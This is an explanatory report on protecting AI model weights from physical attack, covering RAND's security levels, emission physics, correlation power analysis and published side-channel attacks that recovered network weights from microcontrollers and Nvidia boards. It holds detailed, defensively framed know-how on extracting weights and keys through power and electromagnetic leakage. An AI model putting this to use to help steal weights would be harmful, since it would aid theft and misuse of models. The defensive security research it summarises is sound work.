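# Protecting AI model weights from physical leakage, close-range reading and hardware tampering

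## What is protected, and how close an attacker has to be

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its owner. Keeping them private mostly depends on networks, software and staff, but the computer itself can also expose them, because it draws power, gives off radiation and heat, and has wires and chips that a person can touch. Physical protection means stopping someone near or in contact with a machine from learning the weights, or the keys and credentials that protect them.

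American officials knew by the Second World War that equipment can leak secrets through its emissions. The rules and methods for limiting these emissions now go by the US and NATO name TEMPEST, and the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, discusses this history alongside a newer problem, the theft of frontier models (those that match or exceed the best of their day).

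### Why nobody can take a theft back

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND's 2024 figures put the compute for training OpenAI's GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights may reveal it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stealing weights, which can be used immediately, with stealing a research idea, which helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it.

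A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, RAND's lead author, explains that a company's monitoring of its online service stops mattering once the thief runs the model elsewhere, and that further training can remove the guardrails. Asked whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation arrives, Nevo granted that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might gain the thief years. It hardly matters for misuse, since a model that could help someone do something terrible still can after its successor comes out. That seems right, at least until equally capable weights are free to download. RAND likewise accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer publishes it.

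RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. In both, people who had legitimately received a copy passed it on, so neither leak required a probe or an antenna.

### Where the weights lie open

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, describes the layout of an AI data centre. Weights take roughly this path through it.

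The file starts in storage, spread over several tiers of disks and storage servers, where it can stay encrypted. To load the model, a server's main processor copies the file into host memory, the server's ordinary working memory. The weights then go to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split it over many. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and InfiniBand network cables connect the racks. Each accelerator keeps its share of the weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as its processor. At each step of the calculation, the chip copies some of those weights into registers, tiny stores next to the arithmetic circuits, and multiplies them by the incoming data.

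The weights have to be unencrypted only in the registers and the circuits around them, because a multiplier needs the actual numbers. (Schemes for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are too slow for large models.) Everywhere else, whether the weights are exposed depends on choices about hardware, money and speed. Links can carry encrypted traffic if the chips at both ends support it. An ordinary server holds unencrypted weights in host memory, but a server with a secure enclave, an isolated and memory-encrypted part of the processor, can keep them encrypted there. Accelerator memory may or may not be encrypted. Where it isn't, the protection comes from the packaging, which leaves no exposed wires between memory and processor for an attacker to clip onto.

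The unencrypted stretch runs from host memory to the registers on a plain server and shrinks to the inside of a chip on the best-protected hardware, but no machine eliminates it.

### A huge file behind a short secret

Encrypting the weights still leaves something worth stealing, because it moves much of their value from a multi-terabyte file to a key that is typically 256 bits long.

An attacker who works through physical leakage can collect the key far faster than the weights. At 1,000 error-free bits a second, one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to collect, and the key would take a quarter of a second. Real leaks are noisy and need many repeated measurements, so both would take longer. RAND also advises defenders to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than its file, which cuts the 250 years to 25 or less, because versions with only four bits per weight still work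 decently and a fraction of some models may be enough to be dangerous. The gap between weights and keys helps explain why many of the people RAND consulted thought it infeasible to leak a frontier model's full weights through a side channel, and why RAND still took such attacks seriously as a way to get keys. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, also names encryption keys as the typical target. It says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended, in part because proprietary designs make it hard for outsiders to study.

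Several kinds of short secret protect the weights file. Storage keys decrypt the weights directly. Attestation keys sign a machine's statement of its identity and the software it runs, which a careful owner checks before sending the machine any secrets. Someone who extracts an attestation key can make a hostile machine pass for a trustworthy one, and the owner's system will then send it the storage key. Staff credentials (badges, passwords, hardware login keys) open doors and accounts. RAND's interviewees worried particularly about "break glass" access, the emergency rights that let a few administrators or lawyers reach every key at once.

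A stolen storage key is useless without the encrypted file, though, and that file is still terabytes long. The attacker also has to copy it from a disk, a backup or a network link and get it out of the building, and a watchful owner has some chance of noticing such a large transfer.

### Leaks, signals, taps and opened chips

Physical attacks differ in what the attacker exploits, and it pays to keep four of them apart.

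A side channel is an unintended physical output of a computation that depends on the data processed. Nevo's example is RSA, a widely used encryption method. To decrypt, the machine raises a number to a secret power, which it does efficiently by working through the secret bit by bit. In the simplest version, it squares for every bit and also multiplies when the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity, so an attacker can read the secret bits in order from a recording of the power draw. The attack is old, and careful programmers now write RSA so that the sequence of operations reveals nothing about the secret. But the example shows that an attacker can recover a secret without breaking the mathematics or accessing the data directly.

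A covert channel also sends data out through a physical effect, but on purpose. RAND's examples include CASPER, in which malicious software plays ultrasound through a computer's internal speaker to get data off a machine with no network connection. The software has to be on the machine already, so a covert channel only helps an attacker who has found another way in.

In a bus tap, the attacker reads data from the wires built to carry it. The usual tool is an interposer, a circuit placed between two components, such as a memory module and its socket, to observe or alter the data passing between them. The attacker gets a strong, clean signal, and doesn't depend on unintended leakage as in a side-channel attack. Reading a badge by radio is similar, because an unauthorized person uses a radio link that the badge has by design.

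Invasive opening means getting inside the component. RAND describes attackers who remove a chip's cover to reverse-engineer its circuit or copy the code stored on it.

The labels matter because a defence against one kind of attack can be useless against another. A metal enclosure weakens radiation but does nothing about an interposer already fitted inside it. If memory is encrypted, a simple tap picks up only encrypted data, but the encryption circuit handles the key, and its power draw may reveal information about that key.

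### From a probe on the chip to a receiver outside the building

Each step closer requires something of the attacker, such as a forged pass, a bribe or a risk of arrest, but it also gives them a stronger and more detailed signal.

An attacker gets the best measurements with a probe touching the chip or its circuit board, and can single out one region of the chip. Tapping connections and opening chips also require physical contact. The attacker has to remove the case and have time alone with the machine.

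Contactless badges, which draw their power from the reader's field and reply by radio, can be read from a few centimetres away. At this range the attacker usually wants a credential, and can target a person in a lift or a queue instead of a machine in a locked room. RAND cites researchers who forged hotel keycards that used older radio chips, exploiting a weakness that affected millions of rooms. A measuring coil held against the outside of a phone or laptop works at about the same distance.

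An antenna metres from its target can be in the same room or behind a wall. Genkin and colleagues, whose work RAND also cites, extracted a computer's decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost about $3,000. Their result does not cover weights on a rack of accelerators.

An attacker with a receiver outside the premises needs no access to them and can keep listening for months. RAND gives the example of a cipher machine in an Egyptian embassy. The CIA analysed the machine's emissions, then picked them up with microphones in an office on the floor below, just outside the embassy. At greater distances, the signal gets lost in noise from other electrical equipment nearby. Covert channels work better at these distances than accidental leaks because malicious software can choose a strong signal and repeat it until the receiver picks it up correctly.

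### RAND's five levels

The field's standard terms come from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories, and sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They also defined five corresponding security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 or SL3 can "likely" thwart the corresponding attacker, and one at SL2 or SL4 can "likely" thwart most of that attacker's operations. A system at SL5 could only "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by OC5 attackers.

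The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives RAND's scores for the vectors closest to this report's subject.

| Level | Attacker (capacity) | Rough size of operation | Side channels | Penetrating protected hardware | Direct physical access | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | 1 person, days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
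| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | 1 person, weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | 10 people, months, up to $1 million | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, standard operations (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| SL5 | Top states, top-priority operations (OC5) | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

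For comparison, social engineering (tricking staff) scores 3 for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. RAND places a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1, so the SL3 benchmark includes no protection against emissions, SL4 adds protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and SL5 makes it thorough.

The side-channel scores are uncertain because they are a rounded centre of expert opinion, and side channels were among the vectors on which the experts differed most. Equipment for $3,000 fits easily within an OC2 budget, yet RAND gives side channels a 1 even for OC3, with up to $1 million to spend. The most likely explanation is that a score reflects more than the price of the equipment, including whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would bother given the cost and risk. A criminal group that can phish an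 administrator has little reason to put an antenna behind a wall. If so, the 1 reflects what attackers are likely to do, and it could rise as other routes close.

The levels have since moved towards formal standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft for the top level, and the agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on that work and on a RAND standard for SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish the security of weights from that of research ideas.

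Views on whether anyone can reach SL5 have shifted too. In 2024 RAND called it impossible for the time being. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders can now make a facility this secure with proven technologies, provided it only runs finished models and its users accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. This is compatible with Nevo's claim because such a facility gives up most of what a commercial data centre is for.

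### Who controls the room

All of RAND's scores assume the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security. In a data centre, the owner of the room controls who enters and what they carry. At SL3, this means at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for planted devices. An outsider has to get past these controls or work from a distance. The remaining threat is insiders, who may include the staff of a cloud company that rents out the machines but does not own the model.

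Physical access is easier when the model runs on a deployed device. The attacker may own the phone, car or robot that holds the model, or may be the customer on whose premises the server stands. Direct physical access, which RAND scores at 1 for an amateur, then costs the price of the product. The attacker can work with the case off for as long as it takes, with no guards or logs to record it, and can ruin several units while practising. The models are also often much smaller. At the same 1,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte model for a simple sensor would leak in a little over two hours, so leakage that poses no direct threat to a frontier model's weights might expose all of a small model's.

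Once robots are in the field, defenders have to rely on the hardware itself. A manufacturer can give each robot its own key, so that opening one doesn't reveal the key of any other. But all those keys protect the same weights, so an attacker has to open only one robot to get them.

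## How chips leak data and how sensitive a receiver must be

An attacker who opens a robot can try to copy the weights directly from its memory, but one who measures its power draw or radiation has to infer the data from a fluctuating signal. This works better the more closely the signal follows the data and the less unrelated noise it contains.

### Why switching a bit draws current

A chip represents bits as voltages on its wires and on the control terminals (gates) of its transistors, with high voltage for 1 and low voltage for 0. A wire at high voltage holds a little electric charge. To change a 0 to a 1, the chip connects the wire to the power supply and charge flows in. To change a 1 to a 0, it connects the wire to ground and the charge drains away. A wire that keeps its old value draws almost no current.

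Charging one wire draws an energy of CV² from the supply, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. This is a tiny amount, but millions of wires can change together on each tick of the chip's clock. The supply current therefore comes in pulses whose size depends on how many wires change, which depends on the data.

Current also produces a magnetic field proportional to its strength. When the current changes, the changing magnetic field produces an electric field, and some of the energy can travel away as a radio wave. The supply current runs in a loop from the voltage regulator through the circuit board into the chip and back, so each pulse of current produces a pulse in the field around it. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999) described both effects in *Differential Power Analysis*, which introduced the statistical analysis of power draw. They measured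 the current from the voltage across a small resistor in the supply line. A coil or antenna picks up the same pulses without touching the circuit. The resistor measures the total current for the whole chip, whereas a small coil held close mostly picks up the currents right beneath it.

Much of the current is useless to an attacker. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) split it into a part that depends on the data, a part that depends on the operation, a constant part and noise. The attack on RSA described earlier uses the operation part. When a program runs the same operations whatever the secret is, an attacker can use only the data part.

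### Predicting the current from a guess

To use the data part, an attacker needs a leakage model, which is a rule that predicts power draw from a guessed value. The common ones just count bits.

The Hamming weight of a number is the number of 1s in its binary form. The Hamming distance between two numbers is the number of bits that flip when one replaces the other. The Hamming-weight model suits wires that the chip resets to zero before each use, while the Hamming-distance model suits a register that goes straight from an old value to a new one.

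A neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds each product to a running total. Say the total in a register is 6, and the chip multiplies a weight of 3 by an input of 3 and adds the result:

- old total: 6 = 00000110
- new total: 6 + 3 × 3 = 15 = 00001111

The new total contains four 1s, so its Hamming weight is 4. Two positions changed, so the Hamming distance is 2. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) gives the Hamming weight and Hamming distance models as HW(z_new) and HW(z_old ⊕ z_new), where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever its two operands differ.

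Now suppose the attacker knows the old total and the inputs but not the weight, and has to decide whether the weight is 3 or 7. The table shows how many bits would flip in each case.

| Input | New total if the weight is 3 | Bits that flip | New total if the weight is 7 | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 27 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 34 | 2 |

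If the power draw peaks at input 1, the weight is probably 3, and if it peaks at input 3, the weight is probably 7. Correlation power analysis makes this kind of comparison for every candidate weight, using many traces, each a recording of power draw or radiation during one run. For each candidate, the attacker computes the correlation ρ between predicted and measured values, which is 1 or −1 when they lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they are unrelated. The candidate with the strongest correlation is the best guess.

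The method is effective against keys because an attacker can test them in pieces. The 128-bit version of AES, a standard cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try. But an early step of AES handles each of the key's sixteen bytes separately, as Nagpal (2024) explains in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology. This leaves only 4,096 guesses to test, 256 for each byte.

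Some guesses are hard to tell apart, though. If the register starts at zero, weights of 3 and 6 give the same Hamming weight for every input, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits one place. In a cipher, a scrambling step makes a change to one input bit affect all the output bits, so a wrong key byte soon gives wrong predictions. Neural networks have no such step. In noise-free simulations, Qaiss and colleagues recovered an AES key with fewer than ten traces, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of a small image classifier exactly.

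Both models are also simplifications, since real wires differ in length and not every bit flip uses the same amount of energy. A poor model lowers the correlation even when the guess is right, so the attacker needs more traces.

### Where the near field ends

Close to a source, in the near field, most of the field's energy stays around the circuit, flowing out and back on each cycle. Further away, in the far field, the remaining energy travels away as a wave.

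For a source much smaller than the wavelength λ, the boundary between the near field and the far field is at about λ/2π. The magnetic field of a small current loop has three components, inversely proportional to the cube of the distance, its square and the distance itself, and they are equally strong at λ/2π. Doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth well inside λ/2π and to a half well outside it.

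The boundary gets closer to the source as frequency rises. At 1 MHz it is 48 metres away, so a slow fluctuation in a power supply is still a near-field effect across much of a building. At 13.56 MHz, which many contactless badges use, it is about 3.5 metres away, and the badge and reader are well within it.

Larger sources need a different formula, because waves from their edges travel further than waves from their centre and arrive out of step. For a source of width D and a receiver at distance R straight in front of it, the extra path from the edge is about D²/(8R). By convention, antenna engineers tolerate an extra path of up to a sixteenth of the wavelength λ. Setting D²/(8R) equal to λ/16 gives a minimum distance of R = 2D²/λ.

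Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used this formula for an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Its processor runs at 2,565 MHz, which gives a wavelength of 11.7 cm, and they took the chip to be 2.5 cm across. The boundary is then 2 × 2.5² / 11.7, or about 1 cm, and their antenna, at 25 cm and then at 1 metre, was well beyond it. (At about a fifth of a wavelength, the chip arguably counts as a small source. The other formula puts the boundary at 1.9 cm, which changes little.)

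The 2.5 cm value for D is the weak point, because the chip may not be what radiates, as Horvath and colleagues acknowledge. Something that small is a poor antenna at this wavelength, and structures closer to half a wavelength, about 6 cm, radiate much better. The chip's current flows through several of these, including the copper layers of the circuit board and the power cables, and a metal heat sink on top can pick up the field and radiate it again. The boundary distance grows with the square of D, so a radiator 24 cm long would put it at 1 metre, and a whole card of 30 cm would put it at about 1.5 metres, beyond every position Horvath and colleagues measured from.

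They did detect a leak at 1 metre, whether that was in the near field or the far field. But the field halves with each doubling of distance only in the far field, so the result is an unreliable basis for estimating what a receiver ten metres away would pick up.

### The noise floor

The random thermal motion of electrons in any conductor creates noise, which limits how weak a signal a radio receiver can detect. The noise power in each hertz of bandwidth is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts, or −174 dBm, which means 174 decibels (dB) below a milliwatt. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in field strength, because power is proportional to the square of the field.

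A wider band lets in more noise. The receiver in *Kraken* took in a band 2 MHz wide around the chip's clock frequency. That band lets in 63 dB more noise than a 1 Hz band, so the floor is −111 dBm, or about eight millionths of a billionth of a watt. The receiver's electronics add noise too, often a few decibels, and a room full of computers adds much more, so −111 dBm is the attacker's best case at that bandwidth.

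The signal to compare with this floor is the part of the chip's radiation that varies with the data, not the total. Horvath and colleagues model the clock as a carrier wave whose strength varies slightly with the data, as in AM radio. If the data changes the carrier's strength by one part in a thousand, that variation has about a millionth of the carrier's power (60 dB less), so a receiver can pick up the clock clearly while the data is far below the noise. The strongest emission is also not always the most useful. The card radiated much more strongly at its memory's frequency, but Horvath and colleagues tuned to the processor's clock because they expected a closer link to the weights there.

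One way an attacker can improve reception is to use an antenna with more gain, which collects more of the signal without raising the thermal noise floor. In the far field, every additional 6 dB of gain doubles the range. A higher-gain antenna favours one direction, so it also picks up less interference from elsewhere. But at a given wavelength, higher gain requires a larger antenna, which is harder to hide.

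Narrowing the band to a tenth lowers the noise floor by 10 dB, but the recording loses detail in time. A 2 MHz band can follow changes that last about half a microsecond, during which the chip completes nearly 1,300 clock cycles. The value the attacker wants is mixed with everything else the chip did in those cycles.

An attacker can instead reduce noise by averaging, which takes more time. If the attacker can make the machine repeat a computation on identical data, averaging n recordings divides the variance of the random noise by n. Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input, which lowers the noise by 27 dB and in effect moves the floor from −111 to −138 dBm. A side-channel attacker can therefore use signals too weak for ordinary radio communication, provided the machine repeats the computation often enough and the recordings line up in time.

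Averaging does not remove noise that repeats with the computation. When many circuits work in parallel, the attacker wants the signal from one but measures the sum of all of them, which is the same on every repetition. The usual measure of this problem is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the useful part of the measurement divided by the variance of everything else. Brosch and colleagues simulated a row of identical multiplying units with no electrical noise, and the ratio for any single unit still fell towards zero beyond about 16 units. When they built the design on a reconfigurable chip and measured its total power draw, eight units in parallel were enough to hide the correct weights. A coil small enough to cover only a few units can get around this, but it has to sit almost on the chip, so parallel hardware tends to force the attacker to work at closer range.

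### How many traces an attack takes

The attacker never gets the true correlation, only an estimate from however many traces are available. Suppose the correct guess has a small true correlation ρ with the measurements and each wrong guess has none. With n traces, each estimate scatters around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the gap between two such estimates scatters by about √(2/n). For a given wrong guess to beat the correct one only once in 10,000 times, ρ has to equal 3.72 of those standard deviations:

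ρ = 3.72 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28/ρ²

This rule of thumb, from Mangard, Oswald and Popp's textbook, also called *Power Analysis Attacks*, gives 2,800 traces at a correlation of 0.1, 280,000 at 0.01 and 28 million at 0.001. Collecting 28 million traces takes under eight hours at a thousand runs a second, but nearly eleven months at one run a second. The time needed to collect traces is one reason to change keys often.

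For weak signals and a good leakage model, ρ² roughly equals the signal-to-noise ratio, so the number of traces needed is about 28 divided by that ratio. This gives Nagpal's rules that doubling the noise variance doubles the number of traces and halving the correlation quadruples it.

In the far field, doubling the receiver's distance halves the field and quarters the power, so an attack needs four times as many traces. Deep in the near field, doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth, so the attack needs 64 times as many. An enclosure that weakens the field by 20 dB multiplies the number of traces needed by 100. These figures assume that the noise comes from the receiver or its surroundings. If most of it comes from other circuits on the same chip, distance weakens signal and noise together, and the number of traces hardly changes until the receiver's own noise exceeds the chip's.

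The figure of 28 is also too low, because it assumes the correct value is compared with only one wrong guess. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so some wrong guess would probably match the data better by chance. Keeping the overall risk of such an error at one in 10,000 takes about 70/ρ² measurements.

An attacker needs far more traces when wrong guesses correlate with the measurements almost as well as the correct one. On a chip with only one multiplying unit, Brosch and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.79 for the correct pair of weights. The 28/ρ² rule gives 45 traces for that correlation, but they needed about 20,000 because the best wrong pair reached 0.77. Using the gap of 0.02 as ρ gives 70,000, which is much closer but too high, since estimates of strong correlations vary less. For neural networks, 28/ρ² is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

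### Testing for a leak

A manufacturer who wants to know whether a product leaks doesn't have to try every possible attack. The usual check is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which Goodwill and colleagues proposed in 2011. The tester records one set of traces while the device processes the same fixed data each time, and another while it processes random data. At every moment in the trace, the tester then compares the two averages using Welch's t-test:

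t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of a set, s² its variance and n its number of traces. If power draw doesn't depend on the data, t should stay near zero. The protocol in *Efficient side channel testing for public key algorithms* (2015) interleaves the recordings of the different sets so that a slow drift in temperature isn't mistaken for a leak. A device fails if t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5 at the same moment in two independent rounds. The test is repeated because chance alone puts t outside this range at about seven points in a million, and a trace can have a million points.

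A chip can pass this test and still leak. The test compares averages, so it misses a leak that changes only the spread of the measurements, or one that appears only when an attacker combines measurements from several points in time. It can also miss a leak if the chip happens to draw about as much power on the fixed data as it does on average on the random data. And a pass applies only to the number of traces collected. Because t grows with the square root of that number, a difference too small to detect with one set of traces will show up with enough of them.

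For the same reason, failing the test does not mean that anyone can extract the secret. With enough traces, the test flags even a tiny dependence on the data, including data the attacker already knows. Horvath and colleagues found large peaks throughout the trace when they varied the inputs to a small language model, but in their scenario the attacker knows the inputs. The tester can also change the secret at will and watch for a difference, whereas an attacker faces one unknown value and has to predict the effect of each of thousands of candidates.

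*Kraken* covers both detecting a leak and trying to recover weights from it. With the antenna 25 cm from the card, 300,000 traces were enough to show that changing a single weight changed the radiation. Horvath and colleagues then tried to recover three weights from 1 metre away, through glass, with 2 million traces. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target, which left 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They concluded that exploiting the leak at this range is not yet practical.

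## Recovering model weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

In the 1-metre test in *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven weights before they guessed an eighth. They made this assumption because the way a neural network does its sums makes each guess depend on the weights recovered before it.

### Guessing along a running sum

Each neuron, the basic unit of a network, has its own running total of products. Qaiss and colleagues write one update of that total as

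z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

where w(i) is a weight, x(i) is the input it multiplies and z(i) is the total so far.

To test a guess for the weight w(i), the attacker must know everything else that goes into the total z(i). They usually know the first layer's inputs, because they can feed the device test data. The total also depends on every earlier weight in the same sum, so the attacker must already have recovered those. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can compute only after recovering the first layer's weights. The attacker also needs to know the network's design (the number, type and size of its layers) and the order in which the software adds the products, because the measurements reflect only totals that the chip computes.

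The attacker picks the best candidate for w(i) by correlation power analysis, uses it to compute the next total and moves on to the next weight. Researchers, who know the correct weight, report the key rank, which is the number of wrong candidates that scored higher than the correct one. A key rank of 0 means the attack worked.

A mistake about one weight can make the attacker reject the correct value of the next. Suppose the first two weights are 2 and 3, and both inputs are 1. The second step takes the register from 2 to 5, which flips three bits. If the second input is 2 instead, the register goes from 2 to 8, which flips two. Suppose the attacker has wrongly decided that the first weight is 4. Even with the correct second weight, the attacker predicts a step from 4 to 7, which flips two bits, and a step from 4 to 10, which flips three. The predicted count rises when the actual count falls,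 so the correct second weight scores badly.

### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were the first to recover a network's weights from power or electromagnetic measurements, in *CSI Neural Network* (CSI-NN, 2018), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. They ran small networks on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside sensors and appliances, and measured the electromagnetic radiation with a coil close to the chip.

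The networks that Batina and colleagues attacked stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that holds the digits. To limit the number of candidates, they assumed that every weight lay between −5 and 5 and tried values 0.01 apart. With 1,000 traces, they could recover a weight to about that precision. In one test the attack returned 0.890625 for a true weight of 0.89, which they counted as a success. They argued that weights can be easier to steal than cipher keys, because a weight that is off by a thousandth still works, while a key with one wrong bit is useless. They also expected the effort to grow only in proportion to the size of the network.

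Microcontrollers are easy targets because they run slowly and do one thing at a time. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight from one. They recorded 50,000 power traces while the chip ran networks with known random weights, and built a statistical model of how the power draw depends on the product of weight and input. Then they loaded a network with a fixed weight of 1.43 and compared new traces with the statistical model. In repeated trials, they recovered every bit 88% of the time with 73 traces and 99% of the time with 171.

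Fillo and colleagues attacked only one weight out of 67, the first that the network used, and they learned the leakage on the same board they attacked. A thief would have to learn it on one device and attack another, and no two chips leak identically. The strongest wrong candidates were half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the correct weight. Halving a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so the predicted bits for these candidates are almost the same as for the correct weight. With one ordering of the traces, the attack kept choosing 1/256 of the correct weight until it had 446 traces.

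Weights are harder to recover from graphics chips because these chips run hundreds of threads at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from one by physical measurement, in *BarraCUDA*. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers used in robots, drones and cameras. They assumed an attacker who can open the device, knows the network's design and has a second board of the same type to practise on.

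On the older board, the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues attacked the first two layers of an image classifier, EfficientNet, with 16-bit weights. Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. The number of traces needed varied a lot between weights, and 20 million were enough for the hardest. Testing the roughly 35,000 candidates for a single weight took six minutes on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, one card would need more than eleven years for a million weights, although the work is easy to split among many cards. Horvath and colleagues said they lacked the computing resources to recover a full model, but that a state or a well-funded company would have enough.

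The newer Jetson Orin Nano, running 8-bit weights, took only a day to measure. Recovering a first-layer weight took about 300,000 traces on average and never more than 3 million. The attack did not reach the second layer, where the chip adds four products to the total in one instruction, so an attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access.

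In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues returned to the Orin Nano and attacked its tensor cores, the specialised matrix circuits that do most of the computation in modern networks. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. It compares this with the millions needed in *BarraCUDA*, which overstates the improvement. The average in *BarraCUDA* on the same model of board was also 300,000, so the improvement is at most threefold. However, the chip in *Kraken* ran at a higher clock speed and did more work in parallel, both of which make measurement harder.

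Horvath and colleagues got a larger improvement by using each weight more than once. An image network slides each small group of weights, or kernel, across the whole picture, so one trace contains many products of the same weight with different inputs. Combining three such moments in the trace brought one weight to key rank 0 after about 10,000 traces. The attack still depended on choosing the inputs. Horvath and colleagues set three of every four to zero so that each total depended on one weight instead of four. An attacker can do this in the first layer, where the inputs come from outside, but the inputs to later layers are the previous layer's outputs.

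The far-field test on the RTX 4090, which ran the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, had a similar problem. The registers on that card hold sums of eight products, so an attacker who didn't already know seven of the weights would have to recover eight unknown 16-bit numbers at once. The antenna did pick up a real signal through the glass. All three correct weights ranked in the top 12 of 5,106 candidates, and random guessing would rank a weight that high only about once in 425 attempts.

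Horvath and colleagues propose holding the other seven products constant and guessing their sum as a single 32-bit number. That leaves at most 44 unknown bits, or about 18 trillion combinations, for each weight. But the attacker has to control the inputs to hold the products constant, and a language model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker cannot set. They concede that this rules out chosen inputs, so an attacker would have to measure individual multiplications inside the matrix circuits, which nobody has shown how to do from a metre away.

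### When parallel circuits help the attacker

The parallelism that makes graphics chips hard to read can also help an attacker, depending on what the parallel circuits have in common.

Brosch and colleagues studied circuits that multiply the same input by different weights, a common way to compute a fully connected layer (one in which every neuron uses every input). Because the units share an input, their power draw rises and falls together. The other units therefore add more than random noise, and a wrong weight can predict the combined power draw better than the right weight predicts its own share. As a result, eight units were enough to hide the right weight on a real chip, even with 100,000 traces, and about 15 were enough in noise-free simulations.

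More traces would not help much here, because averaging only removes noise that is unrelated to the prediction. If each unit had its own input, the other units would add only unrelated noise, and an attacker with enough traces could average it away. Brosch and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a three-by-three array of units that worked for this reason.

By contrast, the matrix instruction in *Kraken* multiplies the same weights by 16 different inputs at once and writes the results into different registers. The bit flips in all 16 registers depend on the weight under attack, so the attacker can predict the total number of flips and correlate it with the trace. The earlier attack predicted only one thread's share and treated the rest as noise.

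Brosch and colleagues recorded the power draw of the entire chip, while *Kraken* used a tiny coil over one part of the processor. Brosch and colleagues conclude that a chip with more than about 15 parallel units like theirs needs no masking (mixing random numbers into the calculation) against an attacker who can measure only total power. They exclude attackers with local coils, which a robot's owner can use.

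None of these studies tested a close-range attack on a data-centre accelerator. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected their method to extend to one, with several probes recording different parts of the chip at once. The attack would take more effort the more processing blocks the model occupies, and the attacker would have to fit the equipment around a working machine without its owner noticing.

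### Why networks are harder to recover than keys

On graphics chips, none of these attacks got beyond the second layer. Qaiss and colleagues tested how well an attack would work if it continued to the last layer. They simulated measurements without noise, so the attacker had the exact number of 1s or bit flips at every step. They used trained networks, whereas *BarraCUDA* had used random weights.

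The table shows how many of these perfect traces the attacker needed to recover the whole AES key, or to make a copy of a network that classified images as accurately as the original.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher key | 1 (first step only) | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
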